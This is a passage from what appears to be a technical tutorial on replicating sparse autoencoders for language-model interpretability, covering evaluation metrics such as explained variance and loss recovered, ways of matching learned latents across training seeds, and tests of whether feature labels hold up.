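Computing explained variance for each token and then averaging can also change the result a lot. Suppose 127 tokens in a passage each have a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 0.1, while the first token has a squared distance of 3,000 and a squared error of 3. The standard formula gives an explained variance of 99.5%, and the per-token average gives 90.1%. SAELens and SAEBench have both used the per-token average. It is probably the "legacy" explained variance that *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists among its metrics and describes as an incorrect formula.

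Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97% of the variance in activations halfway through GPT-2 small lies along a single direction. When they left out the first token of each passage, the direction with the most variance accounted for only 4%. Their SAE explained 99.6% of the variance over all tokens, but 90.6% when they left out tokens with extremely long activation vectors.

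Their hook point is the same as Bloom's layer 7, where Bloom reported 93% at a similar L0. Their SAE is an eighth as wide as Bloom's and was trained on far fewer distinct tokens, so it is unlikely to be much better. The difference in scores probably comes from the formula or from which tokens each counted. A learner who gets 99% at this layer hasn't necessarily trained a better SAE than Bloom's.

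Because of these extreme tokens, explained variance can also fall on longer passages without the SAE getting any worse. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia-160M at three passage lengths:

| Passage length | Explained variance | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.6% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 88.1% | 17.8% |

Outside the dominant direction, the SAE did slightly better on the longer passages. But its overall score fell because longer passages contain proportionally fewer of the extreme tokens that it reconstructs almost perfectly. With Bloom's SAEs, the large rise in the model's loss shows that the reconstructions did get worse.

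Leaving out the wrong tokens can distort the comparison in either direction. The Qwen Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B were trained without extremely long activation vectors, but the release doesn't give the cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried several cut-offs. For one SAE at layer 7, explained variance was −2% on all tokens and 76% after they removed the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors. At layer 18, removing them lowered explained variance from 77% to 67%.

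Squared error is harder still to compare. Bloom and Marks both averaged it over GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so Marks's error of 0.81 at layer 7 would be 622 in code that sums over them. Bloom also divided it by the variance. Even under a shared definition, squared error varies widely between layers and model sizes, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes.

### The baseline for loss recovered

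The choice of baseline made little difference to Nanda's score, but it can hide a large rise in loss. As an illustration, the intact model might have a loss of 3.3 and the model with the SAE a loss of 3.45, which are close to Bloom's figures for layer 7.

| Loss after ablation | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10 − 3.45) / (10 − 3.3) | 97.8% |
| 7 | (7 − 3.45) / (7 − 3.3) | 95.9% |

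The SAE and the rise in loss are the same in both rows. With the higher baseline, even Marks's loss of 4.38 would score 84%.

The percentage makes SAEs look especially good on the residual stream, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing an MLP's activations removes only one component's contribution. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, warns that the score inflates the SAEs' apparent quality for this reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that scores based on zeroed activations aren't comparable with scores based on averaged ones.

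The rise in loss is easier to compare but still needs context. Bloom called the reconstruction scores "pretty good", with losses below 3.6. A commenter replied that a 0.3 difference in loss is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B on the Pile. The comparison is loose because the datasets and tokenisers differ. Bloom still accepted the point and proposed calling the scores good only relative to earlier results.

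### An order for the checks

1. **Evaluate the reference SAE.** The learner should try to reproduce its published numbers before measuring a new SAE. The settings are usually online. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* gives the hook point, the dataset and the 128-token context of Bloom's layer-0 SAE. Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* describes an OpenAI SAE that is also labelled layer 0, but it reads the residual stream after the first block and has a context of 64 tokens.

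2. **Replace the activations with themselves.** Marks suggested running the code that inserts reconstructions but giving it the original activations. The loss should match the intact model's. If it doesn't, the code is writing the activations back incorrectly or computing the two losses differently.

3. **Match the text and the tokens.** The intact loss is a useful check here. Bloom measured 3.3 on OpenWebText, while Delisle and Tan measured 3.93 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. Passages should be as long as the ones in the published evaluation. Shorter ones can flatter an SAE, because *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that reconstruction error starts near zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. Special tokens have to match too. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but only if the passage begins with the usual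 start marker. Without the marker, the share is still 91%.

4. **Plot the results by position.** An average loss of 4.38 could mean that an SAE is mediocre everywhere or that it works well for 128 tokens and then fails. It is also worth plotting both explained variance and loss. Gao and colleagues found that in layers where the first token's vector is very long, its relative reconstruction error was unusually low, yet inserting the reconstruction harmed predictions at that position more than at others.

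5. **Evaluate the new SAE on the same tokens.** Once the evaluator reproduces the published numbers, the learner can compare the two SAEs directly and no longer needs the table.

Some mismatches in the third step don't change the intact loss. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, has an option called `center_writing_weights` that removes the average across dimensions from everything the model writes to the residual stream. GPT-2's normalisation layers subtract that average anyway, so the predictions and the intact loss stay the same, but the SAE receives different activations. The option should match the setting used to train the reference SAE.

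Too small a sample can also hide a small rise in loss. If the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 3, an average over 8,192 tokens has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the rise Bloom reported at layer 0. A million tokens bring it down to 0.003. Measuring the loss with and without the SAE on the same tokens helps even more, because most of the noise cancels in the difference.

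### What to publish

Marks and Bloom could settle their disagreement because both had released their weights and code. For someone else to repeat the check, a learner should publish:

- the SAE's weights, the evaluation script and the exact library versions (SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a separate branch with fixed versions, kept so that people can reproduce the results in its paper)
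- the dataset, the number of tokens, the passage length and any special tokens added
- which tokens the averages leave out, including any cut-off on vector length
- the formula for explained variance, and whether squared error is summed or averaged over dimensions
- the intact loss, the loss with the SAE and the loss after ablation, to three decimals, with the type of ablation
- L0, and the share of live latents with the number of tokens used to count them
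- the loss on passages of the training length and on longer ones, as Marks proposed.

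## Matching learned features to published ones

Two SAEs can have the same L0, explained variance and loss recovered and still have few latents in common. To compare the latents, a learner looks in the new SAE for a counterpart to each latent in the reference SAE. The matching method depends on whether both SAEs read from the same place in the same model.

### The same model or a different one

If the model and hook point are the same, the two sets of decoder directions lie in the same space and can be compared using only the weights. Differences in preprocessing may need correcting first. Multiplying all activations by one constant, as SAELens does, leaves every direction unchanged, but dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation does not. If two dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a latent with the direction (1, 1) on the rescaled data has the direction (1, 10) in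 the original activations. Those vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so a perfect match would look like a partial one. Multiplying each entry of the direction learned on rescaled data by its dimension's standard deviation before the comparison fixes this.

A large mean activation can cause the opposite error by making unrelated features look similar. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from the middle of Pythia-160M and found that the average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.36, because they all contained the mean. After centring, the average was about zero. Decoder directions that contain some of the mean have the same problem. Two otherwise unrelated directions that each have a cosine of 0.6 with the mean will have a cosine of 0.36 with each other. To check for this, the learner can pair latents from the two SAEs at random and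 confirm that their average cosine is close to zero.

Different models have no common space, even if they differ only in their random seed. What a learner can still compare is when the latents fire on the same text, how they affect the output, and how people describe them. Bricken and colleagues ran their two transformers on the same tokens and computed the correlation between each latent $i$ in one SAE and each latent $j$ in the other:

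$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j] - \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[z'_j]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a latent's activation over the tokens. Each latent's counterpart is the latent most correlated with it. The median of 0.72 reported earlier reflects two sources of disagreement, since both the transformer and the SAE had a new seed.

Two SAEs with 24,576 latents each have 604 million pairs. The easiest way to compare them is to keep a running average of every product $z_i z'_j$, which takes 2.4 GB in 32-bit numbers. Rare latents need a lot of text, because a latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 fires only about ten times in a million tokens, and a high correlation over so few firings can be due to chance. If the models have different tokenisers, the learner can use each latent's highest activation within each word.

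Latents that fire together don't always have the same effect on the output. The two Arabic latents had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their direct effects on the output tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both latents fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicted the full stop that follows. Their effects on all other tokens were mostly noise, but the correlation weighted every token equally.

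Bricken and colleagues therefore also multiplied each activation by the latent's effect on the token that actually came next. Similarity on this measure closely tracked activation correlation, so they treated activation correlation as a good proxy for both. They claim this only for one-layer models, where a latent acts almost directly on the output.

If the reference model isn't public, as with Anthropic's, a replicator can compare latents only with the published descriptions of features. Finding a latent for Arabic script is then weak evidence of a match, because an SAE with thousands of latents will nearly always have some that resemble published ones.

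### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The simplest way to match decoder directions is to give each latent its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. The cosine with that neighbour is the latent's maximum cosine similarity, and averaging it over all $m$ latents gives the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

Several latents can share one neighbour under this rule. One-to-one matching forbids that and looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every possibility. The two rules differ on this invented example:

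| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

A1 and A2 both have B1 as their nearest neighbour, and A3 has B3, so the MMCS is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90. The best one-to-one pairing matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, which averages 0.70. With a threshold of 0.7, all three latents in A have a counterpart under nearest-neighbour matching, but only two do under one-to-one matching. The MMCS also depends on which SAE comes first. Starting from B, the nearest neighbours score 0.95, 0.30 and 0.85, which average 0.70.

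On real SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching usually matters little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got almost the same share of matched latents with either method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two sets of matches overlapped by 98%. Nearest neighbours are much faster to compute, but one-to-one matching is safer for an SAE with many near-duplicate latents.

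Some measures ignore the sign of the cosine. For example, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. In an SAE whose activations can't be negative, opposite directions represent opposite changes, so keeping the sign prevents the two dense latents in an antipodal pair from counting as matches for each other.

Paulo and Belrose match encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. This would exclude Nanda's cluster of rarely firing latents, because only their encoder vectors recurred. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar rule and counts a latent as alive only if its own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1.

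### Chance level and the 0.7 threshold

In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best of $m$ random directions has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

For 24,576 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the formula gives 0.16, slightly above the true average of about 0.15. The chance level falls as the number of dimensions grows, so a best match of 0.3 is well above chance in GPT-2 small but not in the 128-dimensional activations of the tiny transformer described earlier.

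Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. That is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 46°, at which two directions share only about half of their squared length. The threshold is a convention that works fairly well because the similarities tend to form a high group and a low group, with fewer latents in between. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that a stricter one lowered the share of stable latents for every architecture but didn't change the order of the architectures. Because the share depends on the threshold, a percentage of matched latents is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

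Some evidence suggests that pairs above the threshold do correspond. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one SAE's decoder at random, which preserves the angles between its own latents but destroys any correspondence with the other SAE. After the rotation, no latent reached 0.7. They also found that latents with a match in every other seed had a median activation correlation of 0.90 with that match and at most 0.03 with the second-best candidate.

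*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token. After one-to-one matching, the decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 0.40, measured as the intersection divided by the union. On a typical token, then, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in one SAE had their match active in the other. The two findings are probably compatible, because the overlap includes badly matched latents and counts weak activations as much as strong ones, while the 0.90 describes only the best-matched latents.

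Two SAEs can learn identical directions and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose both have two perpendicular directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and a third halfway between them, $d_3$. The activation $d_1 + d_2$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,d_3$, so one SAE could fire latents 1 and 2 while the other fires only latent 3, and both would reconstruct it perfectly. Learners who match latents by direction should also check the activation correlations of the matched pairs.

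### Why 100% is the wrong target

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed differed, but the SAEs shared only 42% of their latents under a strict matching rule. SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

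A published SAE is therefore one of many that the same recipe could have produced. A learner who matched 42% of the latents in one of those Pythia SAEs would have matched as many as a rerun of the original code did.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds fell when they increased the width or $k$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. This fits the results of Braun and colleagues, whose ordinary L1 SAEs learned similar directions from different seeds. Their SAEs trained only to preserve the model's predictions did not, which suggests that many different sets of directions can produce the same output.

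Gerasimov and colleagues measured how reproducible individual latents are. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

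With more training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Width had no consistent effect in this study. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

These studies use different rules, so their headline numbers aren't directly comparable:

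| Study | SAEs | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP, 32,768 latents | encoder and decoder both match | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7, 16,384 latents | decoder matches, averaged over 95 seeds | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 6, 12,288 latents | decoder matches in both of two other seeds | 57% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 16,384 latents | average absolute cosine, one-to-one | 0.80 |

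The studies also disagree about architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while the other two studies that compared them found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung mention dead latents as a possible reason, since these lower the average. For example, if a fifth of an SAE's latents are dead and match only at the chance level of 0.15, while the rest average 0.90, the overall average is 0.75. The L1 SAEs in the study by Song and colleagues did have more latents that rarely fired. More stable SAEs can also reconstruct activations less accurately. At a similar L0, the L1 SAEs trained by Gerasimov and colleagues had 81% stable latents but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

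Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean either SAE is wrong. In an experiment on artificial data, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. Each SAE matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several directions could match one feature, and each run learned a different selection.

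### What recurs when single latents do not

Unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction than stable ones. In the GPT-2 experiment, they fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Many unstable latents fired on fragments such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often covered phrases such as "no longer" or groups of related words. A learner who names features before training can therefore expect a feature for "no longer" to replicate more reliably than one for words beginning with "Tor".

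Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, together they covered much of the same space. In three dimensions, for example, one SAE could have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could have (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also at right angles to one another. Each latent's best match in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.67, so none counts as shared, but both sets span the same space.

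Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared in about a quarter. In GPT-2, the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well. But the space they cover has an effective dimension of around 450 to 500 out of 768, so two unrelated runs would overlap a good deal by chance. The researchers present the mechanism as one cause of seed dependence and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

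The same study trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable across seeds, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Agreement between seeds is therefore a useful check on whether an SAE has picked up anything the model learned.

A learner who does only one training run can still estimate which latents would recur in others. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance). The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, which the researchers hadn't expected. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M also worked on GPT-2 small, with an AUC of 0.77, but only after they rescaled the statistics for the new model.

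### Feature splitting

When the new SAE and the reference SAE have different widths, some mismatches come from feature splitting, as with Anthropic's base64 latents. Anthropic's 512-latent SAE also had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to follow. The 16,384-latent SAE had one for "the" in machine learning prose, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Latents can also merge as the width grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

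Whether a split latent counts as matched depends on the angles between the latents it splits into. Suppose a general latent's direction is the normalized average of three specific latents' directions. If the three are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the general latent, and none reaches the threshold. If they instead have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.82 with the general latent, and all three match. One-to-one matching would then pair the general latent with one of them and leave the other two without a counterpart.

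Bricken and colleagues looked for such families by comparing two latents' activations only on the tokens where one of them fires. Suppose a base64 latent fires on 100 tokens and a latent for base64 digits fires on 25 of them, each at a constant strength. Over all tokens, the cosine between their activations is $25/\sqrt{100 \times 25}$, or 0.5. On the 25 tokens where the digit latent fires, it is 1. The method calculates the cosine on each latent's tokens and takes the higher value, here 1. They linked latents that scored above about 0.4.

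Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an ideal set of features, which narrower SAEs summarise. Later work casts doubt on this. Paulo and Belrose cite a "meta-SAE" that broke latents down into more specific parts, so a latent isn't necessarily a basic unit. They conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, and that their latents are best seen as one useful way to divide up the activations. Leask and others, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that latents are not canonical units because they change with the SAE's width. On this view, matching a published latent is evidence that the method produces it reliably, but not that the model has exactly that feature.

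### Proposals for more consistent SAEs

Several groups have tried to make SAEs agree more with each other. *Aligned Training* fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder vector and decoder direction at 1, because latents with a dot product near zero tend to be uninterpretable. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds throughout training.

Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, so that one latent can replace an antipodal pair. On Pythia-160M, the overlap between active latents rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but reconstructions were slightly worse. They also tried a more powerful encoder, which made the SAEs almost perfectly consistent on artificial data with random directions but less consistent on Pythia.

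Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that had reappeared most often and trained the resulting SAE for about 2 million more tokens. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained about as much variance. However, the method requires training several SAEs first.

These methods change which latents an SAE learns, so they don't belong in a replication of an SAE trained without them.

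### Comparing a new SAE with the reference

Two runs of the same recipe don't learn exactly the same features, so the learner needs to know how well two of their own runs match before judging how well their features match the published ones.

1. Train two SAEs, A and B, with the reference's width, L0, architecture and training text, but with different seeds. The order of the text should differ too. The seed studies above mostly kept it fixed, which Lim and colleagues think makes SAEs easier to match, and the reference SAE almost certainly saw its text in another order.
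2. Remove dead latents from all three SAEs, using the same sample of text.
3. For each remaining latent in the reference SAE, R, find the nearest neighbour in A and in B. Do the same between A and B, in both directions, and average the two results.
4. Record the share of latents at 0.7 or above, and plot the full distribution.
5. Check the activation correlations of the matched pairs.

The percentages below are invented and show how to read the results:

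| | A and B | A and R | B and R | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 62% | 60% | 59% | the new SAEs match the reference about as well as the recipe allows |
| Case 2 | 62% | 34% | 35% | something differs systematically from the reference's training |
| Case 3 | 24% | 25% | 23% | the recipe gives different latents every time |
| Case 4 | 29% | 60% | 28% | run B went wrong |
| Case 5 | 62% | 91% | 61% | A and R may have started from the same weights |

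The match with the reference is low in both case 2 and case 3, but for different reasons. In case 2 it is only 55% (34/62) of the agreement between the learner's own runs, so the learner should look for an error or a difference in settings. In case 3 there is nothing to fix in the replication. A third seed would give three pairs of the learner's own runs to compare, which would roughly show how much their agreement varies by chance.

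It also helps to check which of the reference's latents appear in both runs. In case 1, suppose 50% appear in both A and B, 19% in only one and 31% in neither. If all latents were equally likely to recur, only about 0.60 × 0.59, or 35%, would appear in both, so some latents must recur much more reliably than others. Failing to find a published latent in either run casts some doubt on it but doesn't prove it is spurious.

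A replication should also break down its results by firing frequency, because a low overall match could come entirely from rare latents that needed more training. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

### Differences in width, data and architecture

The learner can't always copy the reference's settings exactly. If the new SAE has twice as many latents as the reference, at most half of them can be paired one-to-one with reference latents. It is then fairer to measure how many of the reference's latents appear in the new SAE. For a baseline, the learner can train another SAE at the reference's width and measure how many of its latents appear in the wider one.

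If the new SAE's training text differs from the reference SAE's, some features may be too rare for the new SAE to learn. For example, an SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a latent for Python imports. The learner can run the reference SAE on the new training text to find which of its latents rarely fire there, and report those separately.

A different architecture or training objective can change the directions themselves. Braun and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with those trained only on the model's predictions and found that the average similarity between nearest neighbours was low, even though the SAEs had the same width and read from the same layer. The learner can measure how much each difference matters by introducing them one at a time. In an invented example, two runs that differ only in seed agree on 62% of latents, changing the training text lowers this to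 55%, and changing the architecture as well lowers it to 43%. A 42% match with a reference that differs in both text and architecture would then be unsurprising.

A hook point that is off by one layer can be harder to notice, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream share many directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents often had a match in the next layer's SAE. If the publisher released an SAE for every layer, as Bloom did for GPT-2 small, the learner can also compare the new SAE with the published SAEs for neighbouring layers. The SAE for the intended layer should match best.

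### SAEs that share an initialisation seed

Two SAEs that start from the same random weights can end up similar partly because neither has moved far enough from those weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains much of another group's success in matching latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. The shared seed also means that agreement between two Gemma Scope SAEs is not a fair estimate of agreement between independent runs.

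Brzozowski and Chung measured how much a shared starting point can increase the similarity between two SAEs' features. On Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK SAEs with independent starting weights had an average matched cosine of 0.80, compared with 0.89 when both decoders started from the same cluster centres. Some of the gain may have come from the cluster centres being good starting points, rather than from the SAEs sharing them.

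Archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder direction from a fixed set of cluster centres, were tested because they had a reputation for being consistent across seeds. When started independently, they moved towards each other only about half as fast as ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, their average nearest-neighbour cosine was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary SAEs.

A learner can cause the same problem by leaving `seed` at the tutorial's value of 42 in every run. Comparing A and B before the first training step would reveal it, because the average best match should be close to chance if their starting weights are independent. The reference SAE's starting weights usually aren't available, but the numbering of the latents can also reveal a shared start. In two independent SAEs with 24,576 latents each, only about one latent should match its same-numbered counterpart. If thousands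 do, the two SAEs almost certainly started from the same weights.

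## Testing whether the features mean what they seem to mean

A latent can recur in every training run and still have the wrong label. People usually label a latent after reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, which may differ from the many passages on which it fires weakly. Checking a label requires evidence about when the latent fires and how it affects the model's output. It also requires controls, because SAEs with random parts can produce latents that look convincing.

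### Examining one latent

The Arabic-script latent A/1/3450 is the best-documented example of such a test. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a latent's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples evenly from them. A list of top examples covers only the highest interval, while a random sample of firings would come mostly from the lowest, since most firings are weak. Across their latents, strong firings fitted the proposed labels better than weak ones, possibly because a latent's direction lies at a slight angle to the true feature, so the latent also responds slightly to other features. Weak firings also affect the reconstruction less, because a latent's contribution is proportional to its activation.

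The next step is to compare the latent with a simple rule. Arabic script has its own blocks of Unicode characters, so a short program can label the tokens. The rule then gives two numbers:

- specificity: the share of the tokens on which the latent fires that are Arabic
- sensitivity: the share of Arabic tokens on which the latent fires.

Suppose a sample of a million tokens includes 1,300 Arabic ones, and a latent fires on 1,200 tokens, 972 of them Arabic. Its specificity is 972/1,200, or 81%, and its sensitivity is 972/1,300, or 75%. Statisticians instead define specificity as the share of non-Arabic tokens on which the latent does not fire. That would be 99.98% here, but a latent that fired on 1,200 random tokens would get 99.88%, so their measure is nearly useless for rare features.

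Bricken and colleagues summarised both properties with the correlation between the latent's activation and the rule, which was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. Other latents fired on some of the tokens that A/1/3450 missed. It missed five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic latent fired on exactly those. When a character was split into two tokens, A/1/3450 fired on the last one and a third latent fired on the first. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that several latents each cover part of what the rule describes, so it helps to check which other latents fire on the missed tokens.

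The rule can also be wrong. The base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with its rule, mostly because the rule also counted hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. The DNA rule was too narrow and missed sequences with spaces, which the latent caught. A learner should read the passages where the rule and the latent disagree before deciding which is wrong. Many features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no simple rule. For those, the learner can label a random set of firings by hand, then search for passages on the topic and count how many the latent misses.

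To see which output tokens a latent promotes, the learner multiplies its decoder direction by the weights between the hook point and the output. For an SAE on MLP activations, this is

$$\text{logit weights} = W_{U}\,W_{\text{out}}\,d_i$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the MLP's result to the residual stream and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for each token. (The formula leaves out the final normalisation.) For the Arabic latent, most of the vocabulary had weights near zero, and a small separate group with high weights consisted of Arabic characters and pieces of them. But a large weight may have no practical effect if the rest of the model has already ruled the token out. In a model with many layers, the formula also misses everything that later layers do with the latent.

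Ablation measures a latent's whole effect on the model's predictions. The learner replaces $x$ with $x - z_i d_i$ on every token, runs the rest of the model and records how the probability of each next token changes. Subtracting from the original activation, instead of from the reconstruction, keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. Removing the Arabic latent hurt predictions of Arabic characters and slightly helped predictions of punctuation that other scripts use. In the opposite test, the prompt was the numbers 1 to 10, which the model would normally continue. Pinning the latent made the model produce Arabic text instead.

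Any change to the activations can alter the output, so the learner should repeat the test with a random direction of the same length on the same tokens. Suppose ablating the latent raises the loss by 0.30 on Arabic tokens and 0.01 on others, while the random direction raises it by 0.02 on both. The label then has good support. If the random direction raised the loss on Arabic tokens by 0.25, those predictions would be sensitive to perturbation in general, and the ablation would give the label little support. A random direction is a weak control because the activations may hardly vary along it. A stricter control is the direction of another latent, chosen at random and scaled to the same length. The same comparison is useful for amplification, as in Pesjak's steering examples.

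### Choosing latents without hand-picking

This examination takes too long to repeat for thousands of latents, so the choice of latents matters. The safest procedure is to list the live latents, fix a random seed and draw the sample before opening any of their pages. Every latent drawn stays in the results, including those the rater cannot interpret.

Bricken and colleagues' blind rater scored features on a 14-point scale: up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strong activations fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. The rater could add a point when only some of the promoted tokens fitted and those had clearly larger effects. The rater considered features that scored above 8 quite interpretable. Writing down a scale like this beforehand makes it harder to become more generous halfway through.

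A uniform sample shows what the typical latent is like, but it can miss a few latents that produce many of the activations. If 50 of an SAE's 24,576 latents are dense and uninterpretable, a sample of 50 will probably contain none of them, even though they may account for a third of the L0. The learner can avoid this by drawing ten latents from each of five bands of firing frequency, then weighting the bands by their size when estimating an overall average. Even with a good sample of 50, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points if half of the latents are interpretable.

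### Automated interpretation

Language models can rate many more latents than a person. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which a latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. A second model, the judge, receives only the description and some new text, and predicts where the latent fires. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

The second step has several versions. In simulation, the judge predicts the latent's activation strength on every token. Bricken and colleagues did this with 60 passages of nine tokens per latent and computed the rank correlation over the 540 predictions. In detection, which takes much less compute, the judge only predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge predicts whether the marks are in the right places.

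Scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use detection with 14 passages per latent: ten random, two from among the latent's strongest, and two sampled in proportion to activation. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, but 50% of the time if there were equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Fourteen passages also give little evidence about a single latent, so this score is only useful as an average over many latents.

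A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent fires on the test passages. It doesn't show that the latent affects the output, and the description may still be too broad. In one of the experiments described next, a latent whose top examples all contained the word "small" got a description about adjectives of size. Random test passages will rarely contain "tiny" or "enormous", so a judge could score well using this description even though it is probably wrong. Adding passages that fit the description but don't contain "small" would expose the mistake.

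### SAEs trained on random models

A more basic doubt is whether an explainable latent reflects anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies. Some copies had every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance. Others randomised everything except the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third set used Pythia's weights from before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

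The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. The trained and randomised models got similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was often similar too. Loss recovered can't be used in this comparison because a randomised model predicts text poorly with or without an SAE.

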